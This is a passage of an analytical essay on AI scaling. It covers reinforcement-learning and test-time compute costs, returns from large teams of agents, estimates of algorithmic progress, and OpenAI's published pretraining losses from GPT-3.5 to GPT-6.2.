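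A commenter named Jacob on *How well does RL scale?* found a gap in the explanation. If reinforcement learning were always 10,000 times less efficient than pretraining, its curve would sit further to the right but have the same slope. To get a shallower slope, the inefficiency has to grow during training. Jacob suggested that longer answers might cause this, and Ord worked out by how much. If answer length grows in proportion to the number of rounds n, each round costs more than the last, and total compute C grows with n²:

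n ∝ √C, so log n = ½ log C + constant

A hundredfold increase in compute then allows only ten times as many rounds. If the gains follow the logarithm of the number of rounds, that increase produces half the gain it would if rounds grew in proportion to compute.

A developer might recover some of this loss by keeping answers short. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) describes training a model with a penalty on thinking time. On some tests, including AIME, the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve the problems with far fewer tokens, and later improved further by lengthening its answers again. Jacob guessed that a gain requiring 100 times more pretraining would take roughly 1,000 to 10,000 times more reinforcement learning, instead of a million. That would still be very expensive, but a company could afford part of the increase.

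Another commenter objected that Ord was comparing different ways to reach scores a model could already reach. The commenter argued that reinforcement learning also raises the level at which extra thinking stops helping, so no amount of test-time compute would bring GPT-4 up to GPT-5. Ord replied that the trained model still needs longer answers to get most of the benefit, so each use costs more. After some discussion, they disagreed mostly about what users would pay.

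### Who pays for longer answers

Many consumers pay about $1 a day for AI. Ord calculated that matching the gain from one GPT number to the next through test-time compute alone would mean charging them about $1,000 a day. He thought most people would pay at most about $10 a day. After one tenfold increase, test-time compute for consumers could therefore grow only as fast as its cost fell, which he estimated as a factor of about three each year. At that rate, a thousandfold increase at constant cost would take six years.

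Epoch AI estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls very roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. On FrontierMath, scoring about 27 percent took 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in those eight months. Epoch AI warns that small models trained to imitate larger ones tend to be more brittle, and that benchmarks may overstate their ability. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) also finds that the price of a given score is falling rapidly, but says that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks required more expensive models.

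Today's best performance will probably be cheap fairly soon, but the best performance at any given time may keep getting more expensive. Rising prices would delay the spread of new abilities by a year or two without stopping progress. They would also leave developers with less revenue in the months after a model's release, when they need money to train the next one. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* suggests that a shortage of compute could push frontier prices up, especially for long tasks that require a model to process a lot of text at once.

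Higher bills may also reflect larger tasks. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* separates using more compute on the same task from taking on larger tasks, and argues that most recent progress probably didn't come from unsustainable growth in test-time compute. A week of programming uses more tokens than fixing a single bug, but a customer will also pay more for it. Ord accepted that businesses might pay 100 or 1,000 times more in areas such as coding, though he was sceptical. His argument is therefore much stronger for consumer chatbots than for software development.

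### Curves with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues measured how reinforcement learning scales in over 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments. They fitted this curve to the share of held-out problems that a model solved:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ is the starting score, and A is the ceiling that the curve approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of the possible gain, and B is how sharply the curve rises. With B at 2, about the value they found for their best method in medium-sized runs, the model goes from 10 to 90 percent of the possible gain as compute increases ninefold, and further compute adds very little.

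The team fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a training run for a model with 8 billion parameters, then continued the run to 100,000. The new scores closely followed the curve's prediction. This is good evidence that scores level off during reinforcement learning for a given model, method and set of problems.

But changing any of these can move the ceiling. With an older method, using more precise numbers in the model's final layer raised the ceiling, A, from 0.52 to 0.61. Allowing longer answers slowed early progress but led to a higher final score. A larger model outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of its reinforcement learning compute and had a much higher ceiling. The model was also trained repeatedly on only about 53,000 problems, so some of the flattening may come from a shortage of useful problems. If so, writing more would help.

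Later results disagree about when the flattening starts. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted two training runs with both a straight line against the logarithm of compute and a curve with a ceiling. The two fits were almost impossible to tell apart over the original range, and the researchers then continued the runs to nearly twice the compute. The model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the one trained on mathematics and code levelled off as the curve with a ceiling predicted. A straight line in a company's chart is therefore weak evidence that the gains will continue.

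Meta published charts of this kind for Muse Spark, with steady gains on training problems and on tasks not used in training. The charts plot performance against training steps instead of compute. If later steps use more compute because answers get longer, the returns to compute are worse than they appear in the charts.

### Thousands of agents at once

An agent is a model that works through a task over many steps, often using tools. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question about the equations of fluid flow. According to Naam, the run used around 10,000 agents for 88 hours, which adds up to about a century of continuous work.

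In an October 2026 analysis, Naam argued that we can learn little from such numbers about what each additional agent contributes. More agents can solve many separate problems sooner, but he thinks they do much less to make harder problems solvable. If output grows as the number of agents raised to the power of 0.5, doubling output takes four times as many agents. With a power of 0.2 it takes 32 times as many, and with 0.1 it takes 1,024. Naam thinks the clearest evidence on large teams is even less favourable, with each tenfold increase in agents adding no more than the previous one did.

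Forecasts of rapid AI self-improvement often assume much better returns from adding researchers. Naam cites a model by Eth and Davidson in which twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers. Another model, by Chan and colleagues, assumes that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times faster. If Naam is right, these forecasts greatly overestimate what a data centre full of AI copies could discover.

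The formula for repeated attempts gives some reason to expect the pattern he describes. Independent agents can find only solutions that a single agent has some chance of finding, and all copies of a model share the same blind spots. Agents that share partial results can do better, because one agent's proof of a small step makes the next step easier for the others. Meta found that several Muse Spark agents working together outperformed a single agent that thought for longer, with similar waiting times. But several agents use more compute than one, so the result is better evidence for speed than for efficiency.

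Naam admits that he has less experimental data than he would like, and the Navier–Stokes result is a reason not to assume that large teams of agents can do only easy work. To find out how much team size mattered, someone would have to run the same model on the same problem, once with 100 agents and once with 1,000.

Hardware leaves some room for larger teams of agents. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* lists an estimate that the memory shipped through 2027 could support 33 to 171 million frontier agents at once. A run with 1,000 times as many agents as the Navier–Stokes run would use 6 to 30 percent of that capacity. If each tenfold increase in agents adds the same gain, that hardware allows only about three more such gains, and the third would be extremely expensive.

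### New abilities or latent ones

Even if the cost were acceptable, reinforcement learning might be limited by what the base model can already do. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning. The trained models solved more problems when given one or a few attempts, but the base models solved more when both had many. The base models could already produce the trained models' lines of reasoning, though less often, and the team concluded that the base model limits what the trained model can solve. Training a model on a stronger model's solutions, by contrast, could add new reasoning patterns.

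If this were always true, reinforcement learning could make a base model more reliable but couldn't replace better pretraining. Results from many attempts can be misleading, though, because some correct answers may be lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would get 64 percent of the problems right at least once in 1,024 tries. To guard against this, Yue and colleagues checked the reasoning behind a sample of the base models' correct answers. But Cheng and colleagues cite later work in which judging the reasoning as well as the answer changed the comparison.

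Their own experiments showed both patterns. On mathematics, reinforcement learning usually raised the score with one attempt and lowered it with 1,024 attempts. On BoxNet, a task that the base model rarely solved, one model's score rose after training on mathematics, from 3.8 to 9.9 percent with one attempt and from 34 to 51 percent with 1,024.

Cheng and colleagues also compared the strategies that a model used on 240 questions before and after training. The trained model used fewer strategies per question, an average of 2.66 instead of 3.24, but 12.7 percent of its answers used a strategy that didn't appear in the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. The base model might have used those strategies if given another hundred attempts, so this doesn't prove that they came from reinforcement learning. The team showed mathematically that making rare strategies more common can increase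 the number of problems solved within a fixed number of attempts, even without any new strategies.

In practice, though, the difference between a new ability and a very rare one can be small. If a model finds a proof once in 100,000 attempts before training and once in five afterwards, its user can now get a proof that was previously out of reach. Further progress depends on whether successes are common enough before training for reinforcement learning to find them.

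*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) reconciles the conflicting results by considering what the base model can already do. If the base model sometimes produces complete solutions, reinforcement learning can make them more common. If it has the necessary skills but rarely combines them, reinforcement learning can sometimes teach the combination. Qu cites an experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which models that had learned two functions separately then learned, through reinforcement learning, to apply one after the other. If the model lacks the skills, it usually needs other training first.

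In Qu's tests on three small models, some could do every step reliably but still didn't improve, because they never produced a complete solution during training, so they had no success to learn from. First showing them a modest number of worked examples that combined the steps was enough to make reinforcement learning effective.

The most direct test of whether this route can replace pretraining uses chess. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, showed them examples of reasoning in chess moves, and then applied reinforcement learning to puzzles. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the models already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes brought out correct moves that the models had almost never produced, but it also reinforced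 some wrong moves.

Models with a lower pretraining loss did better after the same amount of reinforcement learning, and models pretrained on more games improved faster. Pretraining therefore affected both a model's starting performance and how much it gained from each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. The team found the same pattern in a language model with 1 billion parameters, pretrained on 10 to 200 billion tokens of mathematical text.

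Both the chess models and the language model were tiny compared with frontier models, but the results suggest that reinforcement learning can't fully replace pretraining. If developers run out of useful text, each round of reasoning training will start from a weaker model than it would with more text, and will improve it less. The chess results do support spending a larger share of total compute on reinforcement learning as budgets grow. For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share rose from 5 percent at small budgets to 32 percent at larger ones.

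## Smaller models that overtake larger ones

Better methods can also make models more capable without more human text or a bigger network. In *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, the computer scientist Sara Hooker illustrates this with two publicly available models. Falcon 180B, released in September 2023, has 180 billion parameters. Meta's LLaMA-3 8B, released seven months later, has about 1/22 as many, yet Hooker ranks it higher. She had already written in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that it "easily" outperforms Falcon. The result depends on the test, however, and on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Falcon's score is a few points higher in the developers' published results.

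The difference in parameter count also overstates how much training compute Meta saved. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi trained Falcon on 3.5 trillion tokens, while Meta trained LLaMA-3 8B on 15 trillion. By the formula C ≈ 6ND, Falcon took 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and LLaMA-3 8B took 7.2 × 10^23, about five times less, although Falcon has 22 times as many parameters. The factor of 22 is a better guide to the compute needed to run the models, because the arithmetic for each token grows with the number of parameters.

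Even with its extra training text, LLaMA-3 8B has a higher predicted reducible loss than Falcon (0.20 compared with 0.11, by the refitted Chinchilla formula), so Falcon should have been clearly ahead if both had equally good text and methods. Meta must have made up the difference with better data, better training methods or post-training. This fits Hooker's main argument that much of the recent progress came from cleaner training text and from techniques such as instruction tuning and distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's output.

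Hooker's other example is weaker. Aya 23 8B beats BLOOM with 4.5 percent as many parameters, but BLOOM was never a leading model for its size. CSET's *Scaling AI* notes that smaller models trained for longer could already outperform it.

Hooker also plots two years of submissions to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models. Over time, more and more models with over 13 billion parameters scored below the best smaller model at the time. The chart compares the best small model with any large one, including mediocre ones, so it is good evidence that size doesn't guarantee quality. It would show that size had stopped helping only if the best small model beat the best large one.

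Frontier models seem to have become smaller for a while after GPT-4. Erdil (2024), in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*, estimated that the leading models of late 2024 had about a tenth as many parameters as GPT-4, after a 10,000-fold increase from GPT-1 to GPT-4. The newsletter AI Snake Oil pointed out that developers were also training these smaller models for longer, so training compute didn't necessarily fall by a similar amount.

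### Measuring the gain from better methods

To measure algorithmic progress, researchers choose a level of capability, find how much training compute it took to reach that level at two dates, and convert the ratio to a yearly rate:

yearly gain = (F₁/F₂)^(1/t)

F₁ is the compute needed at the earlier date, F₂ the compute needed at the later one, and t the number of years between them. If Falcon and LLaMA-3 8B count as equally capable, F₁/F₂ is 5.3 and t is 0.62, which gives a gain of about 15-fold a year. This assumes that nobody in 2023 could have matched Falcon with less compute. If another developer could have matched it with a third of the compute, the gain would drop to about 2.5-fold a year.

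Researchers therefore use many models instead of a single pair. The best-known study, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), used models from 2012 to 2023 and covered only pretraining. It found that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months, a gain of 2.8-fold each year and 22,000-fold in total.

Ho and colleagues updated this in December 2025 with the capability scores they had calculated from 38 benchmarks. They assumed that a model's capability depends on its training compute F like this:

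capability = k ln F + b

Here k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the methods and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, developers can reach the same capability with e^(Δb/k) times less compute. The estimate of k comes from three generations of Meta's LLaMA models. Models within a generation share the same methods and data, so differences in their scores should come from compute. The average k was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so reaching the same capability took e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, times less compute each year.

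The plausible yearly gain ranges from 1-fold to 50-fold, mostly because k is uncertain. The LLaMA 2 value of k (0.20) gives a gain of about fourfold, and the LLaMA 3.1 value (0.12) gives about 20-fold. A lower k means that compute adds less capability, so better methods have to explain more of the improvement. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of the LLaMA 3.1 value but had no strong reason to exclude it.

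The highest of these estimates comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of AI. The paper combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another composite of benchmarks. For each score level, it drew a line through the models from 2023 to 2025 that had set a new record for reaching that level with the least compute. The median line implies that the compute needed falls 16-fold a year. A weighted average of the lines, with weights chosen by judgment, implies about 60-fold.

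In February 2026 Anson Ho, who worked on both earlier studies, reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. He found published estimates ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year.

| Source | Basis | Yearly fall in compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining only, 2012–2023 | 2.8-fold |
| Ho and colleagues | Frontier models, excluding distilled ones | 6-fold (range 1 to 50) |
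| MIRI | Cheapest model at each score, 2023–2025 | 16- to 60-fold |
| Epoch AI | Ho's best guess, including post-training | 10-fold (80% interval 2 to 50) |

### Why the estimates differ

The estimates differ partly because the studies cover different periods. The 2024 study ends before reasoning models existed. MIRI's data include them, which raises its estimate, though their longer answers offset part of the saving.

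The studies also measure different things. MIRI selected cheap models with high scores, so it may have picked some whose developers had trained them towards the benchmarks. Ho suspects that this effect is real but not large, since models generalise to some extent.

The biggest difference is probably between catching up and leading. MIRI measured how quickly developers learned to match a score that some model had already reached. A developer who is catching up can use the stronger model as a teacher. DistilBERT, an early example of distillation, kept 97 percent of its teacher's performance with 3 percent of the compute used to train the teacher. The apparent gain of over thirtyfold excludes the teacher's own training compute, and distillation requires an existing teacher.

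Better data may explain more of the progress than better algorithms. Ho points out that almost six years separate GPT-2 from DeepSeek-V3, so a tenfold yearly gain would imply a millionfold improvement between two models with fairly similar designs. He finds it more plausible that much of the gain came from carefully filtered and synthetic text. But some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found rapid progress, and he isn't convinced that the data explanation fits the numbers.

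The older estimates could also be too high. The 2024 study assumed that all laboratories had equally good methods at any given time. According to Ho, the economist Parker Whitfill has argued that correcting this could lower the estimated rate of progress by as much as a factor of nine. A simpler comparison supports a moderate rate. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much training compute as GPT-3 and did far better on MMLU, which suggests that training efficiency rose 2- to 5-fold a year. Over the slightly more than five years between the two models, even the lower rate compounds to almost 40-fold.

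### The price of a fixed score

Users benefit from efficiency through lower prices. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach and colleagues matched benchmark results with archived prices from April 2024 to November 2025 to calculate the cost of running each test. Among the models that offered the best value, the price of achieving a given score on tests of science and competition mathematics fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. They had less data on programming, but it suggested a similar rate.

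Better methods explain only part of the fall in prices, because chips also got cheaper and competition cut profit margins. To separate these effects, the team looked at open models, which sell close to cost because many companies can host them. After dividing out the fall in hardware prices, they attributed the remaining decline of about threefold a year to better methods. This rate applies to running models, and the rate for training them may differ.

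The price of reaching a given score fell fastest for high scores. On the science test GPQA Diamond, it fell 31-fold a year in the top range but only 1.7-fold in the bottom range. Yet the cost of running the best models rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because they were larger or reasoned for longer. About half of the measured progress on GPQA coincided with higher spending per test. Open models were the best value at low and middling scores, but most of the top scores came from closed models.

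Cheap models kept overtaking the expensive models of a year or two earlier, but developers kept producing new expensive models that performed even better. This makes Hooker's case for small models harder to apply to the most capable models.

### Matching the best model and surpassing it

If new methods let a developer reach a given capability with a sixth of the compute, the developer can rebuild last year's best model for less or put the savings into a stronger one. If the methods work equally well in large runs, the same budget gives six times the effective compute, which would cut the reducible loss by 27 percent under the refitted Chinchilla formula. Efficiency would then be a reason to keep training large models, because developers would get a better model for the same money. Hooker herself writes that better methods determine the rate of return on compute.

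Ho and colleagues estimate that the best capability scores rose by 0.55 points a year on their scale. With training compute held fixed, they estimate that better methods would have added about 0.3 points a year, with a range from 0.1 to 0.5. On the central estimate, a gain of 1.05 points, equal to the one from GPT-4 to GPT-5, would take about three and a half years without any growth in compute. At the frontier's actual pace, it would take less than two years.

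On the same scale, with k at 0.168, a 60-fold gain like MIRI's would by itself raise the frontier by 0.69 points a year (0.168 × ln 60). That equals the frontier's total yearly rise after it sped up in April 2024, so growth in compute would have contributed nothing, which is hard to believe. Unless k is much lower than the average, 60-fold is a rate for catching up with the best model, not for surpassing it.

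Some methods that make small models good are impractical for large ones. Training a model the size of Falcon on as many tokens per parameter as LLaMA-3 8B would take about 340 trillion tokens and about 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP. That much text is close to the whole effective stock of public text that Villalobos and colleagues estimated. Better text filtering should carry over to larger models more easily, as long as it leaves enough good text.

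GPT-5 is a better example than LLaMA-3 of efficiency raising the frontier. It probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, yet it scored 2.65 on Ho and colleagues' scale, compared with 2.09 for the older model. That gap is about a year of frontier progress. No stronger public model existed for OpenAI to copy, although it could have used its own larger models to write training data. However, GPT-5 used more test-time compute than GPT-4.5.

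Smaller developers could catch up more slowly even if frontier progress continues. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that leading companies may keep their data and methods secret, or develop improvements that work only with their own combination of models and chips. Smaller developers would then benefit less, but they could still catch up eventually if at least some progress remained available to everyone.

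### Methods that pay off only in large runs

Efficiency estimates usually assume that a method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives layer normalisation as an example where this seems true and multi-query attention as one where it doesn't. Layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network in a steady range, sped up the much smaller networks of 2016 and is still common. Multi-query attention, which saves memory while a model reads and writes text, does little for small models but became important as models grew and memory ran short. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* calls a pretraining method scale-dependent if its advantage over earlier methods grows with compute.

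A small difference between two scaling laws is enough to produce this effect. Suppose the reducible loss falls as C^(−α) with an old method and as C^(−β) with a new one, where β is larger. If the old method needs compute C to reach some loss, the new one reaches the same loss with f times less:

f ∝ C^(1 − α/β)

If the exponents are equal, f is constant. If β is larger, f keeps growing as developers scale up, even without a new invention.

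Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested for this by comparing Transformers, the design behind all the models discussed so far, with LSTMs, the older networks that Transformers replaced after 2017. The Transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times less to reach a lower loss, which takes a larger training run.

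Most of the other changes tested each gave less than a twofold gain and seemed to help equally at every scale. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains from all the changes, including the switch to Transformers, predicts a 21.7-fold gain on a small model, but the changes together gave only a 7.9-fold gain.

The team then extrapolated to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, about 10^22 FLOP, and estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold since 2012, or 2.1-fold a year. The switch to Transformers accounted for a factor of 352, and the move from Kaplan's scaling rule to Chinchilla's for a further factor of 3.7. Together they make up 88 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale. For a run of 10^16 FLOP, the gain over the same period may have been only about 20-fold.

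Whether there appears to be any progress at all can depend on the reference model. If a company trained the same design every year with 4.1 times as much compute as the year before, the average growth that Gundlach and colleagues used, its models would appear to become 63 percent more efficient each year compared with an LSTM. But they would always be twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer, so by that measure the growth would be zero. A fast historical rate measured against an old reference model therefore doesn't mean that today's developers are still finding improvements at that rate.

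These results are extrapolated across several orders of magnitude in compute from models with at most 29 million parameters. A slightly different exponent for LSTMs would change the totals a lot. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had found that changes in scaling exponents were negligible, but it relied on published models, whose methods and compute improved together, so the two are hard to separate. Controlled experiments are better suited to the question, but nobody has run this one at a large scale. Scale-dependence also can't easily explain GPT-5, which improved on GPT-4.5 without a larger training run. Ho thinks better data is a more likely explanation for recent gains of this kind.

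If the experiments are right, better methods would improve the most capable models less once training compute stopped growing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) models an extreme case in which improved algorithms help only if there is enough training compute to use them. In that case, even a sudden leap in algorithms would do little until developers built more data centres.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, thinks that the problem is real but small. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, considers a feedback loop in which AI systems take over AI research and improve their own software on a fixed stock of chips. In many models of this loop, progress accelerates if a quantity called r is high enough:

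r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

If growing compute has inflated past estimates of efficiency, r is also too high. Davidson uses invented numbers to show how much this might matter. A company trains a model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. The 2025 methods would have needed 10^26 FLOP to match the new model, so efficiency appears to have risen 3.3-fold. To remove the effect of scale, the company can train a smaller model with the 2026 methods and only 10^25 FLOP. If the 2025 methods would need 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP to match that model, the efficiency gain is only 2.5-fold.

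The bias is modest here because compute only tripled between the two measurements. A comparison that starts with LSTMs includes a decade of growth in compute, which inflates the result far more. Davidson guesses that companies measure their progress every few months, so their internal figures should be nearly right. Outsiders can't check this, and his example would give a different answer if the 2026 methods worked poorly in the smaller run. He asks AI companies to publish the data needed for both calculations.

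## OpenAI's published losses from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2

Outsiders had to judge GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 from benchmark scores, prices and anonymous remarks because OpenAI hadn't published their training losses. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI released *Perplexity and Intelligence*, a post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. It plots the log-perplexity of OpenAI's base models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 and of one newer internal model. These figures leave out everything OpenAI does to a model after pretraining, so they are the most direct evidence so far on whether pretraining had stalled.

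OpenAI measured the loss, also called log-perplexity, on a fixed snapshot of its own code kept out of the training data, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*.

| Base model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.986 | 37.3% |
| GPT-4 | 0.913 | 40.1% |
| Later models up to GPT-5.2 | roughly 0.85 to 0.90 | 41–43% |
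| GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 | 0.871 | 41.9% |
| GPT-6.2 | 0.761 | 46.7% |
| Internal model | 0.732 | 48.1% |

(The last column is the geometric mean, e^(−loss).)

In his text, Pachocki gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4. He also mentions an unnamed model at about 0.76, which matches GPT-6.2. The other values come from press accounts of his plot, so the third decimal place is unreliable. The probabilities are far higher than the 14 or 15 percent that the Chinchilla formula gives for general text, probably because code is repetitive and follows strict rules.

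### Three flat years and a steep fall

The loss fell by 0.073 from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but by only 0.042 from GPT-4 to GPT-5.4, which came about three years later. During 2026 it fell by another 0.110 from GPT-5.4 to GPT-6.2, and the internal model's loss is 0.029 lower still.

The blogger Zvi (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, sees little difference between the base models of GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. He concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. The exception, GPT-4.5, scored about the same as GPT-5.5, which came out more than a year later, so for a while OpenAI built new products on base models that predicted code less well than one it already had.

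This supports part of the case that pretraining had stalled. OpenAI's newest models in 2025 were indeed not built on much better base models than GPT-4. Newport went further, arguing that companies kept scaling up pretraining but gained less from it. GPT-4.5 is the best test of that claim because it was the only much larger model OpenAI released in those years.

GPT-4.5's loss was probably near 0.85, the low end of the range in the table, which would put it about 0.06 below GPT-4. The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 lowered the loss by 0.073. If each half-step in OpenAI's numbering meant ten times the compute, the scaling law predicts that the step to GPT-4.5 should lower it by about two thirds as much, or roughly 0.05. GPT-4.5 seems to have improved by at least that much, which fits Mark Chen's claim at its release that OpenAI was seeing the same returns as before. The check is rough because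 GPT-4.5's exact loss and the compute behind GPT-3.5 are both uncertain.

In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, the machine learning writer Raschka (2026) says the same chart confirms his claim from the year before, that pretraining wasn't plateauing but had become boring next to reinforcement learning. He is right that the method could still improve, as GPT-4.5 and the 2026 models show. But the base models behind most of OpenAI's products did plateau for nearly three years.

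Part of the disagreement comes from plotting loss against dates. OpenAI's later models were probably much smaller than GPT-4, judging by their speed and prices. If a small model predicts text as well as a large one did two years earlier, its developer has made progress, but the line on a chart like OpenAI's stays flat. Raschka would like to see loss plotted against training compute instead. A flat stretch on that plot would mean that extra compute hadn't lowered the loss, whereas on OpenAI's it may only mean that the company hadn't used much more compute.

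In 2025 some observers expected the flat stretch to end. Transformer described it as a pause caused by a shortage of chips and cheaper ways of improving models, and Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. The drop in loss in 2026 fits both accounts, though OpenAI didn't publish the compute figures that would confirm them.

### The change of tokenizer

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 cut text into tokens with cl100k, which has a vocabulary of about 100,000 tokens. OpenAI switched to o200k, which has about 200,000, for GPT-4o. A larger vocabulary contains longer tokens, so the same file becomes fewer tokens, each harder to predict because it covers more characters. Zvi mentions a concern that OpenAI's chart may not correct for this difference.

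Two models that predict a file equally well give the whole file the same total probability, so the loss per token has to rise as the number of tokens falls:

L_new = L_old × T_old / T_new

T_old and T_new are the numbers of tokens the old and new tokenizers produce from the same file. If o200k produces 5 percent fewer tokens from OpenAI's code, GPT-4's loss of 0.913 becomes 0.961 on the new scale.

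| Saving in tokens | GPT-4's loss on the new scale | Fall from GPT-4 to GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.913 | 0.042 |
| 2% | 0.932 | 0.061 |
| 5% | 0.961 | 0.090 |
| 10% | 1.014 | 0.143 |

An uncorrected change of tokenizer would therefore hide some of the progress after GPT-4. If the new tokenizer used about 7 percent fewer tokens, the corrected fall in loss from GPT-4 to GPT-5.4 would be as large as the one in 2026, though it would have taken about three years instead of one. The saving on code may well be small, because the new tokenizer helped most with languages that don't use the Latin alphabet, and programmers write mostly in Latin letters.

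The tokenizer change is unlikely to explain the 2026 drop in loss, unless OpenAI changed the tokenizer again without saying so. It doesn't affect the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, since both used the old tokenizer. The change therefore casts doubt only on the flat part of the curve.

Other developers use tokenizers of their own, so losses per token from different companies usually aren't comparable. Taylor and McCoy, in *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark*, propose a normalised score to deal with this. A simpler remedy is to divide by the length of the text in bytes, which doesn't depend on how a program cuts it up:

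bits per byte = L / (ln 2 × average bytes per token)

If a token of OpenAI's code averaged 4 bytes, GPT-6.2's loss of 0.761 would be 0.27 bits per byte. OpenAI could settle the question about GPT-4 by publishing its series of losses in bits per byte.

### Code as the test

OpenAI tests on its own code because that code has never been public. In the discussion of GPT-4.5 that Lockwood transcribed, one of the model's builders repeated a joke that "a model is its monorepo loss" (a monorepo is a single store for all of a company's code). Pachocki chose this measure for his post because OpenAI relies on it most to track pretraining progress.

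A team that has watched one number for years will have made many choices that improve it, most obviously how much code to include in the training text. Raschka gives this choice as an example of the unglamorous work that may still improve pretraining. More code would lower the loss on OpenAI's codebase even if the model got no better at predicting a novel or a medical record. This could explain part of the 2026 fall, and a second series of losses, measured on general text, would show how much.

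Pachocki acknowledges a version of this problem for older models. He writes that GPT-2's and GPT-3's predictions of code are a poor guide to their general ability, given what they were trained on. He thinks comparing them with modern models on general text should still be informative, but he didn't include that comparison.

GPT-4.5 may have been better at predicting code than at writing it. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believed OpenAI had found GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model, and had considered this "a big disaster". Yet GPT-4.5 predicted OpenAI's code better than the base models of its replacement products did.

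The less accurate of two models can also have the lower loss. Suppose two models each choose between two tokens ten times. The first gives the right token a probability of 0.9 nine times and 0.0001 once, so it picks correctly nine times out of ten, but its average loss is 1.02. The second gives the right token 0.45 every time, so it always picks the wrong one, but its average loss is only 0.80. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that a more confident model scores better only if its accuracy rises enough to match. Real base models are rarely so badly calibrated, so this problem is a reason to distrust small differences in loss but only a weak objection to a fall of 0.11.

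Toby Ord worries that the shape of the whole curve is an artifact of measurement. Zvi, who reports Ord's concern, thinks this is unlikely but possible, and notes that OpenAI admits to having only a small amount of held-out data.

Chance alone is unlikely to have produced the 2026 fall. If the losses on single tokens have a standard deviation of about 2, a sample of 100,000 tokens has a standard error of about 0.006. The real error is larger because neighbouring tokens aren't independent, but every model was tested on the same code, so the differences between models are less noisy than the individual losses. A bigger risk is that such a small sample is unrepresentative. Newer models may have trained on public code that resembles OpenAI's, or on leaked fragments of the snapshot itself. Either would make the recent fall look too steep, while the change of tokenizer would make the earlier years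 look too flat.

### The unknown floor

Pachocki says OpenAI doesn't know the irreducible loss of its code, which is the lowest loss any model could reach. The same fall in loss is a much bigger improvement if the loss is close to that minimum, because it removes a larger share of the loss that better models could still eliminate.

The earlier rule that ten times the compute removes about a third of the reducible loss gives a way to see how much this matters. If R is the loss minus the floor, then:

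tenfold steps = log(R_before / R_after) / log(1 / 0.66)

With a floor of 0.6, R falls from 0.313 for GPT-4 to 0.161 for GPT-6.2, which is equivalent to a roughly 40-fold gain in effective compute, or about 1.6 tenfold steps. With a floor of 0.3, R falls from 0.613 to 0.461, equivalent to a fivefold gain, or about 0.7 of a step. People outside OpenAI can't tell which floor is closer to the truth, and apparently OpenAI can't either.

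The rule also doesn't fit OpenAI's series well. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to general text, with their own tokenizer and much smaller models. If the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 was tenfold, the rule matches the 0.073 fall in loss only with a floor of about 0.77, and GPT-6.2's loss is already below that.

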